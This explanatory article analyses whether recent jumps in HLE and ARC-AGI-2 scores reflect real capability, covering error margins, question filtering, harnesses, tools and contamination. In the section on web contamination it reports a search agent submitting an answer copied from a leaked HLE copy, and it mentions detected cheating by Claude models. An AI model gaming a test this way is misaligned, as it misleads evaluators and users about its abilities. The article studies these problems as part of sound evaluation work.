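The rise from o3's 3% to Gemini 3 Pro's 31% is a gain of 28 points, or about tenfold. The gain in points is much more certain than the ratio, because o3's true rate could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 6%, so the true multiple could be five or far more than ten.

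HLE's organisers write that small movements near zero are "not strongly indicative of progress", because blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions could add almost five points to a model's score, and models can get the same question right on one occasion and wrong on another. These problems are separate from the margin of error, which is narrow near zero (only 0.6 points for GPT-4o's 2.7%). More questions of the same kind would make the score more precise but wouldn't remove the guesses from it.

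### Questions that models failed

HLE's organisers tested candidate questions on six models and removed those the models answered correctly. This made the test harder for every model, but especially for those six, because questions that only other models could answer stayed in.

Imagine 1,000 candidate questions and two equally good models, Old and New. The organisers try the questions only on Old and keep the ones it gets wrong. Then they test both models on the questions they kept.

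| Kind of question | Candidates | Kept | Old gets right | New gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models know the answer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Old knows it | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only New knows it | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Each is right half the time | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Neither can answer | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 50 (7%) | 150 (21%) |

New leads by 14 points on the 700 questions that remain, even though each model would have scored 30% on the full 1,000. Old scores 7% rather than zero because it missed some of these questions by bad luck the first time. Likewise, o1, one of the models used to filter HLE, later answered about 200 of its questions correctly.

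The free gain comes entirely from the third row, the questions that only New can answer. It is large if New and Old can answer very different questions and disappears if they can answer the same ones. It should also shrink when several models filter the questions, because one of them can probably answer most of what a similar new model can. HLE filtered its questions with models from three companies, which should reduce the gain.

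Research on other tests has found this kind of bias. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering questions against one model changed the ranking of others and could make the test unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the filter model. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that filtering can remove whole skills from a test if the filter model already has them. HLE leaves out many of the easier questions that an academic exam on its subjects would normally include, so a score of 50% does not represent half of what such an exam would cover.

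*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) shows how much a model can gain when questions are filtered against a different one. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from a bank of judicial exams, showed a model only the answer options, and dropped the items it could guess. On the rest, the model scored 20%, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, scored 52% on the same items, also without seeing the questions. But ten of the twelve models outside the filter scored at most 1.5 points above chance when tested with a method that cancels any preference for particular answer positions. The gain evidently varies a great deal between models, so a single comparison on HLE can't show how much all later models benefited.

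In the organisers' HLE results, Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the test, scored 7.8%, almost the same as o1's 8.0%. If the filter had lowered o1's score by many points, a capable newer model should have beaten it easily. This evidence is weaker because Claude 4 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, and the table of scores doesn't specify which setting was used. If the organisers ran it without, they compared it with a model that always reasons at length, and the advantage of not having been filtered against could have offset the lack of extended reasoning.

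Comparing Claude 4 Sonnet with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was used to filter the questions and scored 4.1%, 3.7 points below Claude 4 Sonnet. Unless the newer model was worse, being left out of the filtering can't have raised its score by much more than 3.7 points. The effect may have been larger for other companies' models, which had less in common with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

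DeepSeek-R1 is a better test because its developer had no model in the filter and it was widely considered about as good as o1. Phan and colleagues report scores of 8.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.8% for o1 on the text-only questions. The 0.7-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so if the two models were equally good, being outside the filter probably added no more than 2.3 points to DeepSeek-R1's score.

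Older models' scores also suggest a small gain from being left out of the filter. In Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), a leaderboard for the first version of the test, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash each scored 4.2%. Neither was in the filter, and they did about as well as the generally stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were. The filter may have erased the stronger models' lead without giving the weaker ones much of an advantage. In Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision beat o1-mini by 1.5 points, slightly more than the margin of error. This is odd because o1-mini is a reasoning model and Llama isn't, but o1-mini had been in the filter.

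o3-mini's result best fits a larger free gain, meaning one that comes from how the questions were filtered rather than from greater ability. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, 5.6 points more than o1, according to Phan and colleagues. Most of the difference came from mathematics, where o3-mini scored 18.6% and o1 scored 7.4%. o3-mini may have been better at mathematics, or the filter may have removed the mathematics questions that o1 could answer and left some that o3-mini could. These scores can't separate the two explanations, but even if the filter caused the entire difference, the free gain was 5.6 points.

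ARC-AGI-2 is much less exposed to this problem. Removing the tasks solved in 2020 may have lowered Icecuber's score, but it didn't target any of the LLMs in the record.

### Which jumps remain

The table shows the results of both tests for some of the main steps. The margins treat the two scores as independent, so a paired comparison would usually narrow them.

| Step | Change in points | 95% margin | Could include a free gain from the filter? |
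|---|---|---|---|
| HLE: o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.6 | 1.9 | Yes |
| HLE: Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7 | 2.5 | Little, if any |
| HLE: Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6 | 2.7 | Little, if any |
| HLE: Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | Little, if any |
| ARC-AGI-2: o3 to Gemini 3 Pro | 28.0 | 8.8 | No |
| ARC-AGI-2: Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 | 11.2 | No |
| ARC-AGI-2: Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 31.6 | 12.0 | No |
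| ARC-AGI-2: Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 6.6 | 11.3 | No |
| ARC-AGI-2: Gemini 3 Deep Think to GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.9 | 8.0 | No |
| ARC-AGI-2: GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 | 6.1 | No |

Both steps from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could be due to chance, and so could GPT-6 Astra's improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Deep Think is borderline, but task-by-task results would probably confirm it. The other six steps are well outside their margins. They would still be outside if every margin were two and a half times as wide, the worst case that Messing's finding implies, although Opus 4.6's gain on ARC-AGI-2 would be only just outside.

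Question selection can't explain these six either. Models outside the filter get the free gain, so it mostly affects the first step from a filter model to a later one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were both outside the filter, so any free gain in the second model's score was largely in the first's too. The step from o1, a filter model, to Gemini 2.5 Pro could include the free gain. But even if 5.6 of its 13.6 points were free, as in the worst reading of o3-mini's result, the remaining eight would be several times the margin.

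The problem could return with newer versions of the test. On 17 September 2026 the organisers updated HLE-Rolling, a continually revised version of HLE, and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their reserve. If they judged questions easy because current models could answer them, the update removed questions those models got right, and later models may outscore them without being more capable. The jump of almost 20 points on HLE-Diamond is about five times its margin of error, so chance can't explain it. Selection might explain part of it if the organisers favoured questions that the models of September 2026 got wrong.

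## How much of a jump comes from extra computation, tools and surrounding software?

A model's score on either test depends partly on how long it may reason, which tools it has and what software surrounds it. A start-up raised Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score by 23 points without changing the model. On HLE, web search and code add about eight points to a Claude model's score, which is more than the Opus line gained between its last two versions in Anthropic's own tests. So a jump can come from a change of set-up alone. But newer models also tend to score higher under the same conditions and at the same price, so extra spending can't be the whole explanation.

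The effects of extra computation, tools and surrounding software depend on one another, so there is no fixed number of points to subtract for each. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles sorted by concept. When o3 received the grids as text, more reasoning helped it more than being able to run Python code did. When it received them as images, going from low to medium reasoning effort made little difference, but Python helped a lot, probably because it gave o3 access to image-analysis software.

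### Reasoning budget

Most current models write out their working before they answer, and the reasoning budget is how much of this text they may produce. Every token takes computation, so a larger budget costs more, but it doesn't always improve the result. Gemini 3 Pro solved a puzzle with 96 tokens on which Deep Think used 138,000, and Chollet and colleagues observe that the longer reasoning modes produce more text even when a task doesn't require it.

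In late 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000, according to Chollet and colleagues. Spending a hundred times as much raised the score by 12 points, or about six points for each tenfold increase. The o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting, 35 points below the preview's higher score, though the two versions may have differed in more than their budgets.

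GPT-5.2 allows a cleaner comparison because ARC Prize listed several of its settings side by side. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard of 3 February 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort, for $1.39 per task, and 52.9% at extra-high effort, for $1.90. The Pro version scored 38.5% at medium effort, for $8.99, and 54.2% at high effort, for $15.72. Scores under the GPT-5.2 name therefore differed by almost 16 points. The most expensive setting scored only 1.3 points higher than one that cost about an eighth as much, a difference that could easily be chance.

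Stronger models gain less from the top effort settings. Claude Opus 5's scores at high and maximum effort were only two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize found no difference between them on ARC-AGI-1. On HLE, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* puts Opus 5 half a point higher at maximum effort than at extra-high effort.

HLE's organisers found that accuracy rose with output length up to about 16,384 ($2^{14}$) tokens and then fell. This doesn't prove that long reasoning lowers accuracy, because models may write the most on hard questions they can't solve. Either way, a larger token budget doesn't reliably raise HLE scores.

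### Refinement loops and answer selection

A harness can also spend computation by calling a model many times and deciding what to do with the results. One way to do this is a refinement loop, which proposes an answer, checks it against feedback and revises it, repeatedly, for each task. ARC Prize (2025) considered these loops the main theme of that year's progress. The best known is by Poetiq, an AI start-up. From the accounts by ARC Prize and by The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), it works roughly like this:

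1. The harness shows the model the demonstration pairs and asks for a program that turns each input grid into its output.
2. It runs the program on the demonstration inputs and compares the results with the correct outputs, which are part of the puzzle.
3. If anything is wrong, the model receives the feedback and fixes the program.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the program reproduces the demonstrations.
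5. The program produces an answer for the test input, and the harness combines the answers from several independent runs.

The loop works because an ARC puzzle comes with solved examples, which let the harness test a program without the official answer. The harness can't test whether the program follows the intended rule, since two rules may agree on all the examples and differ on the test input. HLE questions have no solved examples, so a loop there has much less to check an answer against.

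Chollet and colleagues report that Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's verified ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31. That is a gain of 23 points, about twice its margin of error, for 38 times the money. Poetiq reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task, while the model alone had scored 37.6% at $2.20. Harnesses also affect scores on ARC-AGI-3. Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an OpenAI-specific adapter.

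Johan Land, an independent researcher, went further by generating many answers and choosing among them. He found that repeated refinement lowered his scores, because it made the candidate answers too similar. Some arithmetic shows the appeal of having many different ones. Suppose a model solves a puzzle on 10% of its tries, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ tries is right is

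$$1-0.9^k,$$

which is 19% for the two attempts that the rules allow and 95% for 29. The hard part is then to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

Land's system collects up to 29 candidate answers for each test grid from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight come from reasoning about the grids as text, ten from looking at pictures of them, and eleven from writing code. This variety matters because a model given a puzzle in the same form each time often repeats its mistake. Land also tried nine ways of writing a grid as text, and a poor one lowered performance by about 10%.

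If the first candidates largely agree, the system stops early to save money. Otherwise, three separate runs of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each judge reads the reasoning behind every candidate, then gives two points to the answer it considers most likely and one to its second choice. The system submits the two grids with the most points as its two attempts. In one puzzle, 12 candidates gave the same wrong grid and eight gave a different wrong grid, but the judges still found the only correct candidate.

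ARC Prize verified a score of 72.9% for the system, at $38.99 per task. The detailed data come from Land's own run on the public evaluation set, where the system scored 76.1%. At least one candidate was right for 144 of the 167 test grids, and the system answered 128 of them correctly. It would have solved eight fewer if it had submitted the two most common candidates for each grid. The judges therefore added about five points, and most of the lead over a single model probably came from the many varied candidates. Land couldn't confirm this by removing one component at a time, because each full run cost about $2,400.

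The table shows what different ways of spending money bought on the semi-private set between December 2025 and early February 2026.

| System | How it spends computation | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | One model, high effort | 33.6% | $0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | One model | 31% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | One model, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | One model, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 |
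| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Refinement loop | 54% | $31 |
| Land's system | Three models, up to 29 candidates, three judges | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | One model, very long reasoning | 45.1% | $77.16 |

Readers can easily lose track of the harness when a score is copied from one document to another. Land's abstract gives 54% as the score of Gemini 3 Pro as a "standalone" model, but his table credits that result to Poetiq. A reader who relied on the abstract would calculate a gain of 23 points from Gemini 3 Pro to the next release, Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead of 46.

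Cost per task is also an imperfect measure of computation. Land's system cost $19.69 per task in his own run and twice that in ARC Prize's test, a difference he attributes to an unreliable connection to OpenAI's models. Even in his own run, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed because of usage limits, timeouts and server errors, and the system had to retry them.

Land's lead over ordinary models didn't last. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month that ARC Prize announced his result. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model scored 69.2%, then the best result for a model in its default configuration. Land's score was less than four points higher, a difference well within what chance could produce.

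ARC Prize had predicted that gains like Poetiq's would move "behind the API", meaning that companies would build them into the models they sell. A company can train a model to explore and check its own attempts, or its servers can run several attempts and return one. To users, either looks like a better model. The ARC-AGI-2 jumps of early 2026 may therefore include some of what Poetiq and Land had been doing publicly. Tools are a less likely explanation, at least for OpenAI's scores from that period. ARC Prize tested the company's models in a mode that stores no data, and Land notes that this mode also switches off their tools.

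### What very small systems can solve

NVARC, the 2025 competition winner, scored 24% at a quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's cost per task. It was trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles and uses test-time training, adjusting the model on each new puzzle's demonstrations before answering. It is therefore specialised for one kind of puzzle, whereas Gemini 3 Pro, which scored only seven points higher, is a general-purpose model.

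The Tiny Recursive Model by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau is a more extreme case. It has 7 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's freely available models, has about 17,000 times as many. The tiny model keeps a draft answer and a set of internal notes. In each round, it updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the current draft, then revises the draft. It gives its answer after up to 16 rounds, so the refinement loop runs inside the network. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025, o3 had scored 53% and 3% on the same tests.

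CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has just 76,000 parameters, which start at random values. It trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and scores 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

Neither the Tiny Recursive Model nor CompressARC can hold a conversation or attempt an HLE question, so the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles they solve evidently require no language or broad knowledge of the world. The designers intended this, but it means a system can improve on these puzzles without becoming more capable at anything else. Specialisation alone can produce a rise from 3% to 24%, like the one from o3 to NVARC. We can't assume it could produce a rise to 90%, because NVARC left three-quarters of the private puzzles unsolved, and those may well require abilities that small specialised systems lack.

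### Tools on HLE

To isolate the effect of tools, the same tester has to run the same model with and without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does this for three models. With tools, Opus 5 could search the web, open pages, and write and run code. It could use up to a million tokens per question with or without them. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* records a similar pair of scores that DeepSeek published for its V4-Pro model.

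| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (August 2026 version) | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5% | 63.9% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the score rose by 6.5 points without tools and 6.8 with them. Tools raised the score slightly more than the new generation did, so Opus 4.8 with tools beat Opus 5 without them. But because tools helped both models about equally, they don't explain the improvement from one to the other. Comparing Opus 4.8's score without tools to Opus 5's score with them is misleading, because it gives a jump of almost 15 points, more than twice the increase when both models are tested the same way.

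DeepSeek's model gained about twice as much from tools as the Claude models did. It trailed Opus 4.8 by seven points without tools and led it by two with them. This may be partly because a model that knows less has more to look up. The companies also ran their own tests under their own rules, and DeepSeek didn't specify which tools it allowed. The rules matter because a search can lead a model to the HLE answers. Anthropic blocks sites it knows discuss the test and marks any answer taken from such a source as wrong.

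Other tests suggest that the gain from tools depends on the questions. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) gave five leading models web search on a difficult knowledge test, which raised their scores by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The weakest and strongest models gained the most, so knowing less can't be the only reason that search helps. Tools made almost no difference on ArxivMath, a set of questions from recent mathematics papers, where Anthropic measured 90.8% for Opus 5 without tools and 91.3% with them. There was little room for improvement, but looking things up is also of limited use when the answer has to be derived.

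In *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, all 12 models improved when they could use a terminal and the web. Without tools, the best model with freely downloadable weights trailed the best proprietary one by 12.4 points. With tools, the gap was 4.4 points. The order of the models changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean an identical order). If HLE behaves similarly, scores with tools will make models look more alike than they are in knowledge and reasoning. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know which system answers more questions.

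### Is a bought score a real capability?

One reply is that a capability that depends on extra computation is still a capability. If Poetiq's harness solves a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro fails on its own, a customer with a similar problem could use the same method. People also do better with more time, a calculator and a library. ARC Prize itself writes that "refinement is intelligence", so its objection can't be to refinement loops themselves.

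This reply is convincing about what a company can now get done for a given price. It is less convincing about whether the new model is better than the old one, because the harness may account for the improvement. A harness may also be useful for only one kind of task. The Decoder reports that when someone raised this objection, Poetiq conceded that its ARC solver is specialised but said the larger system behind it is meant for general use. Chollet and colleagues consider the refinement harnesses they have seen to be specific to their domains. They think more general ones are feasible wherever something can check the answers, as a program's output can be compared with a puzzle's examples, but much valuable work has no such check.

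The cost of reaching a given score usually falls quickly, which weakens high cost as an objection. The o3 preview cost an estimated $20,000 per task to score 88% on ARC-AGI-1. Just over a year later, Land's system scored 94.5% on the same test for $11.40 per task. On ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq's system scored 54% for $31 per task in December 2025, and by early February GPT-5.2 had scored 52.9% for $1.90 with no outside harness. Harnesses also became cheaper to run. According to The Decoder, Poetiq claimed 75% on the public evaluation set for under $8 per task after replacing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2.

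These prices reflect discounts and cheaper hardware as well as better models, so they don't measure technical progress alone. But comparing two models at the same price can still show whether the newer one scores higher only because more money was spent running it. In Land's copy of the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort beat Claude Opus 4.5, the leading commercial model before it, by 15 points and cost 50 cents less per task. For HLE, Anthropic plotted its models' scores against their cost and found that Opus 5 beat every other Claude model at any given price.

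## Had the models already seen the questions or trained on the format?

HLE's questions have been public since early 2025, so most of the models in the record could have seen them in training, and the scores alone can't show how much that helped. Models with web access can also find the official answers during the test, though two studies suggest that this adds only about half a point to two points. ARC-AGI-2's official scores come from unpublished puzzles, which a model can't have memorised unless they leaked. But ARC Prize believes that developers trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, and it can't say how much this raised the scores.

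The table separates the ways earlier exposure could raise a score. Format familiarity is the advantage a model gets from training on many tasks of the same kind without having seen the test tasks.

| Route | Scores at risk | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | HLE; public ARC-AGI-2 sets | Higher scores on public questions than on comparable hidden ones |
| Answers found on the web during the test | HLE with tools | Extra right answers where the model found a copy, which vanish when those sites are blocked |
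| Leaks through companies' interfaces | Semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set | Higher scores on the semi-private set than on the private one |
| Format familiarity | Mainly ARC-AGI-2 | Equal scores on public and hidden tasks, but lower ones when the same ideas appear in an unfamiliar form |

### HLE questions in the training data

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 separately from older models in its results table, because the developers of those three had access to the questions. That doesn't prove the developers used them, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored no higher than o1, which was released before the questions were.

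Test questions can get into the training data by accident. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a developer's web crawler can pick up the test file itself, or a blog post or worked solution that reproduces the problem, and a collection of practice questions can include items like those on the test. Some developers also add test questions on purpose to raise their scores. Paraphrases and translations also count as contamination, so a filter that removes only exact copies will miss some of it.

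HLE has two safeguards against accidental training on its questions. Access to the official copy is gated, and the file contains a canary string, distinctive text that lets developers find the file in their data and delete it. Both fail once somebody republishes the questions without them. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found ungated copies of HLE online, and some uploaders had removed the canary string. Developers also filter test material out of their training data, a process called decontamination, which Anthropic covers in about four pages of one system card. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to see how well such filtering worked.

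A model would have to memorise many answers to produce a large jump in score through memorisation alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 1,960 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and Gemini 3 Pro got about 420 more right. If Gemini 3 Pro were no more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would have had to memorise the answers to more than a fifth of the questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed.

The scores rule out thorough memorisation of the public answers. A model that had memorised them would score close to 100%, and in September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 still missed almost 39% of the text-only questions. Partial memorisation remains possible, and could even produce a steady rise in scores if each new model's training data contained more copies and discussions of the questions than the last one's.

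HLE's organisers keep some questions private to detect whether models have trained on the public ones. After the launch, they reopened submissions, received thousands more questions, and kept a second private set for future evaluations. They describe the late questions as similar to the originals in difficulty and quality, which a fair comparison requires. But the results table has only one accuracy figure per model, so it doesn't show how any model did on private questions.

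Testing a model on private questions would show whether memorisation has a large effect on its public score, but could easily miss a small effect. If a private set had 500 questions and a model scored about 40%, the difference between its public and private scores would have a margin of error of about 4.7 points. The comparison could therefore detect a ten-point inflation but would probably miss a two-point inflation. Each test would also send the private questions to the company that runs the model, so they would gradually become less private.

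Another way to check for memorisation is to write fresh questions of the same kind. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes how researchers did this for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The new version, LiveBrowseComp, uses only facts from the previous 90 days, and without web access every model scored below 2% on it. People solve about as many of its questions as of the old ones, in about the same time, but the models scored some 25 to 40 points lower even with web access, so much of their apparent skill at searching was evidently memory.

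That drop can't be used to estimate how much HLE scores are inflated. The models may have remembered the facts behind BrowseComp's questions rather than the questions themselves. That undermines BrowseComp, which is meant to test searching, but recalling an obscure fact about hummingbird anatomy is a legitimate way to answer an HLE question without tools. A fresh HLE would therefore have to use facts that the original didn't, but that are old enough for the models to have learned.

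### Answers found on the web during the test

HLE's organisers report that removing the easily searchable questions left the leading models' scores about the same. But that step couldn't account for copies of the test itself, which spread after the release.

Han and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often search agents found such copies. In May and June 2025 they ran three of Perplexity's agents on HLE and logged every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if one of those pages was a copy of HLE on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. Sonar Pro retrieved a copy for 84 of the 2,500 questions, or 3.4%, and the share was almost the same for the other two agents. In one log, Sonar Deep Research compares its own answer with the official one from an unauthorised copy and submits the official one.

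The agents did better on the contaminated questions than on the rest, by more than 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. A gain of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions raises the whole score by only about half a point.

The answers could also be on sites other than Hugging Face, so Han and colleagues tried other restrictions. Search of any kind roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's HLE score. Blocking Hugging Face reduced that gain only a little, and limiting the search to pages from before HLE's release reduced it noticeably more. Some pages from after the release must therefore have helped, but they could have been copies of the questions, discussions of them or ordinary new material on the subject. The date filter also depends on information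 that some pages lack, so it lets through an unknown number of later pages.

The half-point estimate may not apply to the better-known models. The researchers also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect that the companies' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, this protection was an unintended result of how 2025 search tools worked, and later tools may well lack it.

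A second study looked at what the agents found, rather than only at where they looked. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions, one of which was a group of 149 from HLE. They distinguished between a search that merely turned up a link to a site known for hosting tests, a page with the question's wording, and a page with the question and its answer. These are the HLE results:

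| What the agent's searches turned up | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of test material | 77 | 20.8% |
| Only a link to a suspect site | 66 | 27.3% |
| The question's wording but not its answer | 3 | 0% |
| The answer | 3 | 100% |

The researchers put the inflation at up to 4%, which matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions, 24.8%, and its score on the 77 with no sign of test material. But this method attributes the whole difference to contamination, even though the other 72 questions may have been easier. Finding a suspect link is weak evidence, and on two of the other tests the agent did worse on questions where it found one. The gap between the 77 and the 72 is about eight points, with a margin of error of 14 points, so it could be due to chance.

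Only three questions clearly leaked. If the agent would have missed all three without the leak, its score would have been 22.8% instead of 24.8%, an inflation of two points. Web search raised the number of right answers from 23 to 37, and the leaks can explain at most three of those 14. (The method for detecting answers isn't perfect. It found 83% of the leaks in a check on another test, so a missed case or two is possible.)

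HLE may become more exposed as it ages. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions published in 2022, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Yet exposure doesn't always change a score much. Wang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions on an older medical test, MedQA. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so leaked answers could add little. A leaked answer is more likely to raise the score on HLE, where models still miss many questions.

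Developers can reduce these leaks by blocking sites that discuss HLE, as Anthropic does. According to a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the block covers both search results and pages the model tries to open, and Claude Opus 4.6 then reads every transcript and flags suspicious answers. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a gain of 7.9 points, which is close to the gains of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5.

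The checks miss some cases. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's HLE score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% because a better detector had found three more cases of cheating. With tools, Opus 5 scored 6.8 points higher than Opus 4.8, a gain of 170 questions. Undetected leaks could account for that gain only if they were far more common than those three cases, and more common in Opus 5 than in Opus 4.8. Leaks could matter more for a developer without such checks. If DeepSeek took no similar precautions, they may explain part of the 17 points that tools added to V4-Pro's score.

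Outside researchers could judge this better if they could see what the models looked up. Han and colleagues recommend that developers of open agents publish complete logs and that companies with closed agents publish at least summaries. They also warn that published logs can spread the questions further.

### Leaked ARC-AGI-2 puzzles

Nobody can find the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 answers with a web search, but the puzzles pass through the AI companies' servers during testing. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that this carries some risk of leakage.

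An accidental leak would probably not raise scores much. A company that kept the requests and trained on them would have the demonstration pairs and the test inputs but not the official outputs, because ARC Prize doesn't send those. To benefit much, it would have to solve the puzzles first. People who meant to cheat could do that easily, since a typical ARC-AGI-2 task takes a person about 300 seconds, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, and one person could work through all 120 in about ten hours. In principle, deliberate cheating of this kind could explain an entire jump in scores.

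No direct evidence shows that AI companies kept the test puzzles and trained on them, and two facts make this an unlikely explanation for the overall rise in scores. ARC Prize tests OpenAI's models in a mode in which the company keeps no data. Scores for models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also rose steeply within a few months of each other, so each company would have had to keep the puzzles, solve them and train on the answers at about the same time. Testing the same model on the private set to see whether its score falls would settle the question, but commercial models can't be tested on that set.

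### Training on the puzzle format

ARC Prize's main evidence of format familiarity comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on one puzzle. ARC Prize presents the grids as lists of numbers, with no mention of colours or ARC, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". In the official ARC colour scheme, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A model that knew the ten ARC colours but assigned them to numbers at random would have a 1 in 90 chance of matching both numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are represented in the model well enough for it to recognise the test from the layout of the numbers.

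The trace is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material. But ARC puzzles and their colour scheme have been public since 2019, so a model could learn the scheme from ordinary web pages. The trace doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, or that familiarity with the colours helped it solve any of them. Chollet and colleagues think familiarity with ARC material does help models, but write that they can't measure by how much or tell whether the developers intended it.

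ARC Prize found the trace before the biggest jumps, when testing the first Gemini 3 models, which scored 31% (Pro) and 45% (a preview of Deep Think). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% a few months later. Since the lower-scoring models already recognised the format, recognition can't be the whole reason for the rise. Google may have given the later model much more practice, or the model may reason better, but we can't tell which from the colour names.

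Practice on a large scale is feasible because a computer can produce the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple procedure:

1. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC format.
2. A model tries to solve them and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the solutions.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
5. The improved model starts again from the first step.

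The loop can run to millions of puzzles, none of which needs to be a copy of a test puzzle. The model practises reading grids from lists of numbers, recognising common kinds of rule, and checking a guess against the examples. It may therefore have little left to work out when it is given a hidden puzzle.

An invented example shows why the number of puzzles matters. Suppose every ARC rule combined a few of 200 basic ideas, such as "fill the holes" or "mirror the shape". There would be about 1.3 million possible sets of three ideas, and five million random three-idea puzzles would cover about 98% of them, so a hidden three-idea puzzle would nearly always resemble one from training. But there would be about 2.5 billion sets of five ideas, and five million puzzles would cover only 0.2% of them. Practice would then help mostly by teaching the individual ideas, and the model would still have to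 work out how they fit together.

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 to require that kind of combining, but says the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones too closely. The organisers made them similar so that the sets would be equally hard. As a result, practice on puzzles like the public ones also prepares a model for the hidden ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* says ARC Prize believes this kind of training happened "either incidentally or intentionally". ARC Prize requires its competition winners to publish their code, and Land released more than seven million lines of prompts, answers and reasoning from his run on the public puzzles. A company that trains on web data could therefore pick up a lot of practice material without trying to do well on the test.

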